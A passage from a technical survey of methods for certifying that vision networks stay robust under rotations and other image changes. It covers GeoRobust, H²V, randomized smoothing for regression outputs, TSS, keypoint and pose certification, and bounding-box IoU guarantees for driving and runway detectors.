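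K is hard to find. In one dimension, the smallest valid K is the largest slope of h, but measuring slopes between queries gives only a lower bound on it. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proves that an image rotated with bilinear interpolation changes at a bounded rate, so a valid K exists if the network also has a Lipschitz constant. But the value of K depends on the network's weights, and computing a network's smallest Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm is known. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid K, but it is usually far too large unless the network was built to have a small one.

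### GeoRobust and H²V

GeoRobust, the tool of Wang and colleagues, searches without a known constant. It builds on DIRECT, an optimization algorithm from 1993. For a single angle, it looks for the lowest value as follows:

1. Query the middle of the range.
2. Cut the range into three equal parts and query the middle of each outer part. The middle of the central part is already known.
3. Select the parts that could contain the lowest value for some choice of slope. Large parts and parts with low values are favoured.
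4. Cut each selected part into three, and repeat until the budget runs out or the parts reach a minimum size.

The original algorithm selects at most a few parts per round. GeoRobust selects more, because a graphics processor can run many images at once.

If the search has no minimum part size, it eventually splits every part, so it converges to the true minimum of any continuous function. With n parameters scaled to a range of length 1, the remaining error after T rounds is below K · (T + 1)^(−1/n). For the spiky function, K is 42 on this scale, so an error below 0.1° takes up to about 420 rounds. This bound also requires K, so the theorem can't be used to decide when to stop if K is unknown.

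GeoRobust estimates a lower bound while it runs. It takes the lowest value found so far and subtracts the largest measured slope times half the width of the part of the search space where that value was found. The bound is correct if the true minimum lies in that part and the measured slope is at least as steep as the descent to it. Querying the network cannot confirm either condition.

The spiky function shows how the estimate can fail. To find its maximum, GeoRobust would search for the minimum of −h. When the range is divided into nine equal parts, the highest output found is 3.89° and the steepest measured slope is 0.5, so the estimated upper bound is 4.0°, which is below the true maximum of 5.35°. With 27 parts, a query lands near the peak, the measured slope rises to 9.5, and the estimate becomes 5.67°, which is a valid upper bound. If the spike were narrower, the estimate would stay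 too low until the range was divided more finely.

Wang and colleagues tested GeoRobust on classifiers. It reported 98.2% of digits as robust to rotations of up to 50° either way, and 74.8% of CIFAR10 images as robust to rotations of up to 10°. A grid search with 2,000 queries per image gave the same percentages. This agreement is reassuring, but the grid search can also miss a narrow spike. GeoRobust used 244 queries on average in these single-parameter tests. Its minimum part size allowed only 243 parts, so it had in effect searched a whole grid.

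The search saves more queries and time over a grid search when the transformation has several parameters. For combined rotation, scaling and shifts of ImageNet photographs, GeoRobust took about 1,300 queries and 4.5 seconds per image, while a grid search took 100,000 queries and 251 seconds. The share of images reported as robust was 46% with both methods. On a classifier with 230 million parameters, GeoRobust took 10.5 seconds per image. A steering network would need two searches, one for the lowest output and one for the highest.

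*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) presents H²V, a method that turns a search over several parameters into a search over one. It uses a Hilbert curve, a line that winds through every point of a square or cube. *Using Space-Filling Curves and Fractals to Reveal Spatial and Temporal Patterns* (2025) describes building one by dividing a line into four pieces and a square into four smaller squares, assigning one piece to each square, and repeating the process within each.

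A short step along the curve can cover a much larger distance in the square. With d parameters, two positions s and t on the curve satisfy

distance in parameter space ≤ c · |s − t|^(1/d)

for some constant c. This property is called Hölder continuity. With two parameters, a step of 1% of the curve's length can move the parameters by up to 0.1c, so the search needs finer steps than it would for a single angle. For rotation alone, d is 1, no curve is needed, and the condition is the ordinary Lipschitz one.

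H²V refines its estimate of the Hölder constant as it runs. Its developers acknowledge that it can settle on a local minimum and wrongly report a network as robust. They identify conditions under which it is provably sound, and use heuristics elsewhere to reduce the risk. They found no incorrect results on many benchmarks from VNN-COMP and *SoundnessBench*, which is designed to expose unsound verifiers. These tests are strong evidence, but they don't prove that results on other problems will be correct. The developers also ran H²V on image classifiers with up to 152 layers, vision transformers and video classifiers.

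### Smoothing the output with noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the search for K by replacing the network f with a smoothed network g. To compute g(x), one adds random noise to many copies of the image x, runs f on each, and combines the outputs. If the image changes slightly, its noisy copies come from almost the same distribution as before, so the combined output cannot change much, even if f has a sharp spike.

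There are three common ways to combine the outputs. Suppose that five noisy copies give 3°, 4°, 4°, 5° and 84°.

- Mean smoothing takes the average, 20°. A single extreme output can move it a long way.
- Median smoothing takes the middle value, 4°.
- Trimmed smoothing drops the most extreme values and averages the rest. Without the lowest and highest, the average is 4.33°.

Median smoothing gives a certified range directly. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel, an event that has probability p for noisy copies of the original image still has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) after the image moves by a distance R, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Applying this to the events "the output is at most q" and "the output is at least q" shows that the median for the moved image lies between the Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) quantiles of the outputs for noisy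 copies of the original. With R = σ/2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles.

Zhang and Frank's baseline, α-smoothing, is a trimmed method that estimates the probability that a noisy output falls inside an acceptable region. In its guarantee, that region is centred on the original network's output, although the user deploys the smoothed network. Zhang and Frank instead use mean smoothing and centre the region on g(x), the prediction the user receives.

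### The radius from the variance

Mean smoothing needs a limit on extreme outputs, for which Zhang and Frank use the variance C of f's output under the noise. The certified radius then follows in four steps.

1. Let e be the noise and δ the change to the image. Let W be the probability density of a noisy image around x + δ, divided by its density around x. Weighting the outputs around x by W gives the average around x + δ. Since W averages 1,

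   g(x + δ) − g(x) = average of (f(x + e) − g(x)) · (W − 1).

2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this average is at most √(C · V), where V is the average of (W − 1)².
3. For Gaussian noise, V = exp(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1.
4. The output therefore stays within the tolerance ε if C · (exp(R²/σ²) − 1) ≤ ε². The largest such R is

   R = σ√(log(1 + ε²/C)).

C alone cannot guarantee a better radius, because some function f reaches the bound exactly. Zhang and Frank find this worst-case function with the calculus of variations.

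For a tolerance of 10° and σ = 0.5, the formula gives these radii:

| Standard deviation of the output, √C | Certified radius R |
|---|---|
| 40° | 0.123 |
| 20° | 0.236 |
| 10° | 0.416 |

More noise increases the factor σ, but it usually scatters the outputs more, which increases C. It can also make the smoothed predictions less accurate, so the noise level has to be tuned.

### What the gradient adds

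The variance does not distinguish a steady slope from fluctuations that largely cancel in the average. The gradient of g does. Let G be this gradient. Its length ‖G‖ is the fastest rate at which the smoothed output changes as the image moves. One can estimate it from the outputs alone, because

G = (1/σ²) · average of f(x + e) · e.

The slope accounts for σ²‖G‖² of the variance. Zhang and Frank prove that the output can shift by at most

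R‖G‖ + √(C − σ²‖G‖²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²).

The first term is the shift caused by the slope. The second covers everything else, and for small R it grows with R² instead of R. A flat smoothed network can therefore have a much larger certified radius than one computed from its variance alone. The radii below are for σ = 0.5, a standard deviation of 20° and a tolerance of 10°.

| Information used | Certified radius |
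|---|---|
| Variance only | 0.236 |
| Variance and ‖G‖ = 40° per unit | 0.250 |
| Variance and ‖G‖ = 10° per unit | 0.335 |
| Variance and ‖G‖ = 0 | 0.398 |

At 40° per unit, the slope explains all of the variance, so the gradient hardly helps. The bound depends only on the length of G, so there is no need to estimate its direction, which would take far too many samples for an image with thousands of values. When the output has fixed limits, as a steering angle does, Zhang and Frank also use those limits and the mean output to tighten the bound numerically.

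### The digit-angle test

In Zhang and Frank's digit test, the network outputs the rotation angle and the perturbation is pixel noise, so the test provides no guarantee about rotating the input. The table gives each method's results at a tolerance of 10°, using the best of five noise levels for that method.

| Method | Best σ | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance, gradient and output limits | 0.75 | 0.210 |
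| Trimmed smoothing (α-smoothing) | 0.06 | 0.120 |
| Mean, variance and output limits | 0.06 | 0.090 |

The gradient more than doubles the radius, and without it the method does worse than the trimmed baseline. At noise levels of σ = 0.5 or more, the baseline certified no digit because too few noisy outputs fell inside the acceptable region.

The radii are still small. Successful attacks at σ = 0.5 needed perturbations about 3.4 times the certified radius on average. If a 2° rotation moves a steering image a distance of about 10, as in the earlier illustration, a radius of 0.21 covers about a fiftieth of that distance.

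A second test used an existing network that estimates a person's age from a photograph, without retraining it. At a tolerance of six years, the mean radius was 2.15 with the gradient, 1.65 without it and 0.82 for α-smoothing, which certified nothing for 59 of the 100 photographs. The gradient therefore helps when the network predicts ages as well as angles.

The certificates hold only with high probability, because C and ‖G‖ are estimated from random samples. Zhang and Frank set the confidence at 90%, but their confidence intervals are asymptotic, so this level is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. They acknowledge this limitation and find the approximation accurate from about 10,000 samples, but the age test used 5,000.

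Sampling can underestimate the variance when extreme outputs are rare. Suppose that a network's output normally has a standard deviation of 1°, but is off by 180° for one noisy copy of the input in 10,000. The true variance is about 4.24. With 5,000 samples, there is a 61% chance of seeing no extreme outputs, in which case the estimated variance is about 1. With σ = 0.5 and a tolerance of 10°, the radius from the variance formula would then be 1.07 instead of 0.89, about 20% too large. Zhang and Frank blame sampling error for the two attacks that succeeded inside the certified radius in the digit test, one of them at only 39% of that radius.

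### Smoothing over the rotation angle

A 2° rotation changes too many pixels for a noise radius to cover, but one can randomize the angle instead of the pixels. The smoothed network then averages f over many random rotations of the image. If rotating by γ and then by β were the same as rotating once by γ + β, rotating the input would only shift the distribution of random angles. The formula R = σ√(log(1 + ε²/C)) would then apply with R and σ in degrees.

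For example, suppose random rotations with a standard deviation of 5° make a steering output vary with a standard deviation of 2°. With a tolerance of 1°, the certified radius would be 2.36°, which covers the steering experiment's full range of ±2°.

Interpolation breaks this argument, because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels. For example, if a row of pixels has brightnesses 0, 1, 0, shifting it by half a pixel spreads the bright pixel into two of 0.5. A second half-pixel shift gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, whereas a single shift by one whole pixel leaves one pixel with a brightness of 1. Similarly, an image rotated twice by 15° differs from one rotated once by 30°. Rotating an already rotated input therefore produces images that the smoothed network would never generate from the original.

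*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) solves this for classifiers with two layers of smoothing. The inner layer adds pixel noise, which makes the classifier's answer constant within some distance E of each image. The outer layer averages over random angles. If E is at least as large as the interpolation error, the inner classifier gives the same answer for the twice-rotated image as for the once-rotated one, so the argument about angles holds again.

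They bound the interpolation error in several ways, and the guarantee depends on which one they use:

- The heuristic version ignores the error, so it gives no certificate.
- One distributional version estimates E from training images. It then holds for a new image with some probability, such as 99%.
- Another calculates E separately for each test image. This gives a smaller E, but it requires the original, unrotated image.
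- The individual version starts from the image that arrives, which may already be rotated. It uses interval arithmetic to enclose every original that could have produced it, and bounds the error for all of them.

The last version addresses a problem that arises when the input has already been rotated. With pixel noise, if a noisy image x′ lies within R of the original x, then x also lies within R of x′, so a certificate of radius R for x′ covers x. If x′ is instead a rotated copy of x, rotating it back does not restore x, because the blending in the first rotation lost detail. A certificate for further rotations of x′ therefore does not guarantee the same answer for x.

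With E estimated from training images, 85% of digits were correctly classified and certified for rotations of up to 30°. On CIFAR10, only 19% to 25% of images were, partly because the base classifier, trained to tolerate noise, was only 56% accurate. For ImageNet, bounding the interpolation error took too much computation, so Fischer and colleagues estimated it by trying ten random rotations, and those certificates formally cover only random attacks of that kind.

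TSS, a framework by Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, separates transformations by whether they combine cleanly. Gaussian blur does, because blurring twice equals one stronger blur, so TSS smooths over the amount of blur. For rotation it adds only pixel noise and works through a grid of angles:

1. Rotate the original image by each angle in the grid.
2. Certify a pixel-noise radius around each rotated image.
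3. Bound the distance from any allowed rotation to the nearest image in the grid. This uses only the interpolation formula and a Lipschitz constant for it, so it does not involve the network.
4. If this distance is within every certified radius, the classifier is robust over the whole range.

TSS certified 30.4% of ImageNet images for rotations of up to 30° either way. GSmooth, a successor from 2022, uses a second network to imitate the transformation. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, GSmooth certified 65.6% of CIFAR10 images for rotations of up to 10°, while TSS certified 70.6%.

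### When the output is a number

Fischer et al. and Li et al. both certify classifiers, whose answers stay the same as long as the interpolation error is below a threshold. A regression network's output can shift with any error, so even a small interpolation error widens the certified range.

In their digit experiment, Fischer and colleagues used an error of E = 0.45 and pixel noise of σ = 0.25. If the inner layer were a median-smoothed regression network, an error of that size could move its output anywhere between the 3.6th and 96.4th percentiles of the noisy outputs, which is almost their full spread. A classifier, however, passes the same test if at least 96.4% of the noisy copies get the right class.

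The grid method of TSS adapts more easily. Let ρ be the largest distance from an allowed rotation to the nearest image in the grid, and let C be the largest output variance at any grid angle. For a mean-smoothed steering network, the certified range would be

[lowest g in the grid − Δ, highest g in the grid + Δ], with Δ = √(C · (exp(ρ²/σ²) − 1)).

Suppose the grid has 4,000 angles and ρ = 0.15, at the low end of the earlier estimate for pieces of 0.001°. With σ = 0.5 and an output standard deviation of 5°, Δ is about 1.5°, so the slack is at most about 3°. But 10,000 noisy copies at each angle would require 40 million runs per image, which would take about 19 minutes at 28 microseconds per run, the time FGV takes per piece. For 99% confidence at all 4,000 angles together, the estimates at each angle may fail with a probability of at most 0.0000025, which requires wider confidence intervals.

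Statistical errors are also harder to control. A classifier's samples are either right or wrong, so exact confidence bounds exist for any number of samples. The same bounds work for a median, because each output is either above or below a given value, but they do not work for a mean. One wrong sample in a thousand shifts the percentiles used for the median by about 0.1 percentage points, but it can shift the mean of a steering output between −90° and 90° by up to 0.18°, and the mean of an unlimited output by any amount.

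### Which network, what certainty and what cost

The methods differ in whether their guarantees cover the original network or a smoothed replacement.

| Method | Network covered | Certainty | Published cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a proved K | Original | Certain | Depends on K |
| GeoRobust | Original | No stated probability; correct if its estimates hold | 0.18 s for digits, 0.72 s for CIFAR10 |
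| H²V | Original | Certain under its soundness conditions | No comparable figure |
| Zhang and Frank | Smoothed, under pixel noise only | 90%, asymptotically | 5,000 noisy copies in the age test |
| Fischer and colleagues, E from training images | Smoothed | 99%, if the bound on interpolation error holds for the image | 22 s for digits, 90 to 351 s for CIFAR10 |
| TSS | Smoothed | High probability | 17.7 s for digits, 1,201 s for ImageNet |

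The times come from different hardware, but they differ by enough to reflect the number of network runs. GeoRobust needed 244 runs per image for a single parameter. On CIFAR10, Fischer and colleagues used 50 or 200 random angles with 15,000 noisy copies each, which makes 750,000 or 3 million runs.

A smoothing certificate does not apply to the original network, so it could not replace the 180° range for the ordinarily trained steering network. The car would have to steer with the smoothed network, which needs many runs for every camera image, even without computing a certificate. In the heuristic version of Fischer and colleagues, a prediction from 1,000 random rotations took 0.95 seconds for a CIFAR10 image and 5.4 seconds for an ImageNet image, mostly for rotating the images. A camera that takes several pictures per second would need a much faster implementation or fewer samples.

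Fewer samples make the steering angle itself less reliable. The certificate covers the exact average, but the car can only estimate it. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 5°, an average of 1,000 samples has a typical error of 0.16°, and an average of 25 has a typical error of 1°. A safety check would have to add this error to the certified range.

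## How are keypoints, poses and boxes certified?

Many regression networks output positions. A keypoint network marks landmarks in an image, such as the nose and wingtips of an aircraft. A pose estimator predicts an object's position and orientation, and an object detector draws a box around each object. These networks are harder to certify than a steering network because they have several outputs and the correct outputs can change when the image changes.

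### Targets that move with the image

If an image rotates by θ, its keypoints rotate too. Let k be a keypoint's true position in the original image and R_θk its position after the rotation. The quantity to bound is the error

e(θ) = f(P(x, θ)) − R_θk.

The network is within a tolerance t if neither coordinate of e(θ) exceeds t in size at any allowed angle.

If a keypoint starts 100 pixels to the right of the image centre, a rotation by θ puts it 100 sin θ pixels above its original height. Over ±2°, its true height relative to the original therefore ranges from −3.49 to 3.49 pixels. The table compares three networks that predict this height.

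| Predicted height | Width of the output range | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 3.49 |
| 100 sin θ + 0.2 | 6.98 | 0.2 |
| −100 sin θ | 6.98 | 6.98 |

The width of the output range is misleading here. The network with zero width ignores the rotation, and the two networks with equal widths are the best and the worst of the three.

A verifier can bound the error piece by piece. If the output lies in [l, u] over a piece and the target lies in [a, b], the error lies in [l − b, u − a]. As with the earlier two-pixel network, subtracting the intervals adds slack. For a perfect network with exact output ranges, treating a 4° range as a single piece gives an error range of ±6.98 pixels. Splitting it into 40 pieces gives ±0.17, and 4,000 pieces give ±0.0017. Linear bounds avoid most of this slack. Over ±2° the target stays within 0.001 pixels of a straight line in θ, so if the output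 bounds are also lines in θ, subtracting the target cancels the movement they share.

A fixed target is reasonable when the transformation does not change the correct answer, as with brightness, or moves it by much less than the tolerance. For example, a keypoint 5 pixels from the centre moves only 0.17 pixels under a 2° rotation. Yang and colleagues also used a fixed target in their steering test, since a slight camera tilt does not change the road's curve.

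### From a pose tolerance to keypoint tolerances

When a network has several outputs, users often care about a quantity computed from all of them. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies a system that estimates the pose of a parked airliner. A network produces one heatmap for each of 23 keypoints, and the peak of each heatmap marks the keypoint's position. The standard Perspective-n-Point algorithm then finds the pose for which the aircraft's known three-dimensional points would appear at the marked positions.

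The user sets a tolerance on the pose. The base setting was 10° around each axis, and 4, 4 and 20 metres along the three axes. Luo and colleagues turn this into a check on the network in four steps:

1. Approximate the effect of small keypoint errors on the pose by a linear formula. The pose tolerance then becomes a set of limits on weighted sums of the 46 keypoint coordinates' errors.
2. Find a separate tolerance for each coordinate, as large as possible, such that every combination of errors within these tolerances satisfies all the limits.
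3. Divide each heatmap into cells the size of the keypoint's tolerance, with one cell centred on the true position.
4. Treat the cells as classes, and prove that the average score of the correct cell stays the highest. An ordinary verifier for classifiers can do this.

The allowed images were blends of an original photograph with altered copies of it. Each altered copy had one added object, such as a person or a vehicle, or a different brightness or contrast. The weights of a blend add up to 1, so added objects can appear faded, but two of them can't both appear solid in the same image.

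The main network had about 657,000 parameters and took images of 64 × 64 pixels. The table gives the share of images certified, out of those for which the network estimated an acceptable pose from the unaltered photograph.

| Change to the image | Base tolerance | 1.5 times the base |
|---|---|---|
| Four altered copies, objects beside the aircraft | 55.3% | 85.5% |
| Four altered copies, objects overlapping the aircraft | 28.0% | 50.4% |
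| Brightness, up to 2 levels out of 255 | 56.0% | 88.5% |
| Contrast, up to 1% | 56.0% | 87.4% |

The method also ran on a ResNet-18 with 12 million parameters and images of 256 × 256 pixels, with squares of 3 × 3 random pixels as the added objects. At 1.5 times the base tolerance, it certified 93.5% of images with squares away from the aircraft and 94.0% with squares over keypoints. The images with squares over keypoints took 26 minutes each on average.

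These certificates do not strictly prove anything about the pose, because the heatmap step assumes that each heatmap has a single symmetrical peak and the linear formula is only approximate. Luo and colleagues supported the assumption with statistics from 7,000 images. They tested the formula on 15 million sets of keypoint errors at the extremes of the separate tolerances, and 99.90% of these gave an acceptable pose at the base setting. Shrinking the keypoint tolerances by a safety factor of 1.5 raised this to 99.9993%, but lowered the certified share for objects beside the aircraft from 55.3% to 16.7%.

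### Why separate tolerances are conservative

Suppose a system estimates an aircraft's distance from the gap between its nose and tail in the image, and can tolerate an error of up to 4 pixels in that gap. If each point has a separate tolerance, it can be only 2 pixels, because the points might move in opposite directions. The check then fails if both points move 3 pixels to the left, even though the gap is unchanged.

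Separate tolerances lose far more with 46 coordinates. Luo and colleagues drew random pose errors within the base tolerance and computed the keypoint errors that would cause them. Only about 3 in 100,000 of these keypoint errors fell inside the separate tolerances. The arithmetic resembles IBP's, because the separate tolerances must satisfy each limit with its weights replaced by their absolute values.

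*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) keeps the joint limits instead. Its example has two keypoints in a 3 × 3 image, and their four coordinate errors must add up to between −1 and 1. Thirty combinations of whole-pixel errors satisfy this rule, but the separate tolerances allow only three of them.

The method first encloses all the heatmaps the network could produce from the allowed images. A mixed-integer solver then searches this enclosure for a set of heatmaps whose peaks break the joint limits. If none exists, the keypoints are certified. If the solver finds one, the result is undecided, because the enclosure also contains heatmaps that no allowed image produces. The 23 heatmaps have 94,208 pixels in total, each a possible peak. The method discards pixels that can never be the highest, which left an average of about 53 yes-or-no variables for objects beside the aircraft at the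 base tolerance.

Luo and Liu compared both methods on the smaller network. They also tested that network on 100 random blends for each image. The share of images that pass this test is an upper limit on the share that either method can certify. The table shows results for four altered copies with objects beside the aircraft.

| Pose tolerance | Passed the test | Certified jointly | Certified separately |
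|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | 100% | 97.0% | 53.0% |
| 5°; 2, 2 and 10 m | 100% | 98.0% | 0% |
| 2°; 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 99.5% | 62.1% | 0% |
| 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 90.7% | 7.2% | 0% |

Separate tolerances therefore caused nearly all the failures at 10° and 5°. At 1° the joint method also fails, and Luo and Liu attribute this to the loose enclosure of the heatmaps. The last row covers only 97 of the 200 images, because the other 103 missed the tolerance even before they were changed.

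Images are harder to certify when objects overlap the aircraft. At the base tolerance, the joint method certified 95.4% of images with one altered copy but 51.6% with four, although every image passed the test in both cases. With four copies, the joint method took 231 seconds on average, compared with 66 for the separate method. The joint certificate is a proof about the keypoints, but the limits still come from the linear formula, so the guarantee on the pose remains approximate.

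### Bounding the overlap of two boxes

The usual measure of a predicted box is its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, meaning the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, certify a lower bound on the IoU in two steps. An ordinary verifier first bounds the positions of the predicted box's left, right, bottom and top edges. A second calculation then finds the lowest IoU that these bounds allow.

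Suppose the true box is a 10 × 10 square and each predicted edge may be off by 1 pixel either way. Plain interval arithmetic bounds the shared area and the combined area separately. The shared area is at least 8 × 8 = 64 and the combined area is at most 100 + 144 − 64 = 180, so the IoU is at least 64/180, or about 0.36. No predicted box has an IoU this low, because the bound combines the shared area for the smallest possible box (64) with the area of the largest (144).

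Cohen and colleagues avoid this contradiction. They prove that the IoU falls as any edge moves away from its true position, so the lowest value occurs with every edge at one end of its interval. Checking these combinations gives the exact minimum. In the example, the minimum is 0.64, for an 8 × 8 box inside the true one, so the box now passes with a required IoU of 0.5.

The bound is still somewhat loose because each edge has a separate interval. If the predicted box keeps its size and only shifts by up to 1 pixel in each direction, the true minimum IoU is 81/119 = 0.68.

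The same error in pixels lowers the IoU more for a small object. The true boxes in the runway images of Cohen and colleagues covered between 70 and 706 pixels. If every edge of the predicted box is 1 pixel too far in, the IoU is 0.57 for a true box of 7 × 10 pixels and 0.85 for one of 20 × 35.

The calculation assumes that the true box stays fixed. Rotating the image would move the box and change its shape, because detectors output upright boxes. If a 100 × 40 rectangle rotates by 2°, the smallest upright box around it measures 101.3 × 43.5. For an object of another shape, the new box depends on the object's outline, so it cannot be computed from the original box alone.

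### A vehicle that turns or changes distance

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies detectors that find the vehicle ahead in CARLA, a driving simulator. The vehicle either turns by up to 30° left or right or stands anywhere between 10 and 15 metres away, so the true box around it moves too. Some of the detectors use a camera, some use LiDAR (a laser scanner that records points in space), and some combine the two. The output is a three-dimensional box with seven numbers: three for position, three for size and one for direction.

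The method combines median smoothing with a grid, much as TSS does for classifiers:

1. Simulate the scene at steps of 0.1°, which makes 600 intervals for the full range.
2. In each interval, run the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the camera image and the laser points.
3. Bound how far any scene between two steps can differ from the nearest simulated one. Call this distance M_x for the image and M_p for the points.
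4. Read off a range for each of the seven numbers from the percentiles of the noisy outputs.
5. Compute the lowest IoU that these ranges allow.

If σ_x and σ_p are the noise levels, the percentiles in the fourth step are Φ(−r) and Φ(r), where

r = √(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²).

For example, if M_x is 0.3 times its noise level and M_p is 0.4 times its own, r is 0.5, which gives the same percentiles as in the earlier median smoothing example.

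The published theorem compares these ranges with a single true box, but that box must move with the vehicle from one interval to the next. A car about 4.5 metres long does not overlap its earlier position after moving 5 metres, so the good results at 10 to 15 metres would make no sense if the box were fixed.

The benchmark has 62 scenes for each kind of movement. The table gives the share of scenes in which the detector always reports the vehicle with a confidence of at least 0.8, and the share in which the IoU is always above 0.5. The tested figures are the smoothed detectors' worst results at steps of 0.01°.

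| Detector | Sensors | Detection certified, ±30° | IoU ±10°: tested | Certified | IoU ±30°: tested | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 82.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 100% | 100% | 54.8% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 53.2% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No detector does well on both measures over the full range. FocalsConv always detects the vehicle but places the box badly once the vehicle turns far enough. At ±10° its boxes passed every test but none was certified, so the bounds there are probably loose. When the distance varied from 10 to 15 metres, CLOCs had a certified detection share of 61.3% and a certified IoU share of 48.4%, compared with 83.9% and 80.7% in tests. The other three detectors had no certified boxes.

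The guarantee is weaker than FGV's or DeepG's. It covers the smoothed detectors, with 95% confidence, and depends on an unproved assumption. Because a simulator has no formula for the image, Huang and colleagues assume that no two scenes within a small enough interval differ by more than the scenes at its ends. They checked this on random pairs of camera images from six locations. A reflection that appears only between the ends of such an interval would violate the assumption.

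### Rotating an image and rotating a scene

Rotating a flat image has the same effect as rolling the camera around its viewing axis, and every new pixel outside the corners comes from the original image. But when a vehicle turns, its side comes into view, and the original image may not show that side at all. Interpolation cannot supply the missing pixels, so Huang and colleagues need a simulator.

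Camera movement lies between these cases. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* gives formulas for a camera moving in front of a flat surface, such as a road marking or a traffic sign. They do not account for objects that block the view or nearby objects that shift against the background. If the camera only rotates in place, these restrictions do not apply, and the formulas hold for a scene of any shape.

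A certificate for a flat rotation gives no guarantee about a sideways turn, or the reverse, because the two movements shift pixels differently. With a focal length of 200 pixels, a sideways turn of 2° shifts the source point of the central pixel by 7.0 pixels and that of a pixel 100 places to the right by 8.9. A flat rotation of 2° does not move the centre.

| Work | What changes | Does the target move? | Guarantee |
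|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, steering | Flat image rotates | Assumed not to | Certain |
| Cohen and colleagues, Super-DeepG | Flat image rotates, shifts, scales or shears | No, a class label | Certain |
| *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* | Camera moves before a flat scene or turns on the spot | No, a class label | Certain |
| Cohen and colleagues, boxes | Noise, brightness, contrast | No | Certain |
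| Luo and colleagues | Added objects, brightness, contrast | No | Relies on the shape of the heatmaps; statistical for the pose |
| Luo and Liu | Added objects, brightness, contrast | No | Certain for keypoints, approximate for the pose |
| Huang and colleagues | Vehicle turns or changes distance | Yes | 95% confidence, with an unproved assumption |

Neither keypoint method covers rotation. Luo and colleagues state that blending images does not capture a moving object or a new camera viewpoint. Adding rotated photographs to the blend would not fix this, because a blend of two rotations shows the aircraft twice, so no keypoint has a single correct position.

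### Runway detection

Several of these efforts address aircraft landing, but each covers only part of the problem. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) verified a network that steers a landing aircraft from camera images. They modelled how the aircraft's position determines the image and combined that model with the network, so that existing verifiers could check the whole system.

As far as Cohen and colleagues know, their box method was the first to address the stability of a runway detector's boxes in this way. They used 40 synthetic images of one airport, Reykjavík, in clear weather, taken 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles from the runway. The network was small, with three convolutional and three linear layers, and output a single box. The image changes were also small, at most 0.002 per pixel for noise and 0.02 for brightness. Larger detectors propose many candidate boxes and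 pick the one with the highest score, but the proof assumes that the same candidate always scores highest.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* covers camera movement during an approach, but only for a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible. The analysis revealed practical weaknesses in the classifier under such movement. Super-DeepG handles flat rotation, also only for classifiers. Cohen and colleagues name extending Super-DeepG to object detection, with "its specific constraints", as the next step for runways.

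None of these works certifies a runway box under rotation. Much of the software exists, since Super-DeepG and the box method both build on auto_LiRPA. The box calculation would also need a true box that moves with the angle, which requires the runway's outline and an angle range split into small pieces. In a 256 × 256 pixel image, a point 128 pixels from the centre moves 0.22 pixels over a 0.1° piece. If the verifier treats the true and predicted edges as independent, that movement alone could lower a perfect detector's certified IoU to about 0.90 for a 7 × 10 pixel runway. Pieces of 0.01° would reduce the drop to about 0.01.
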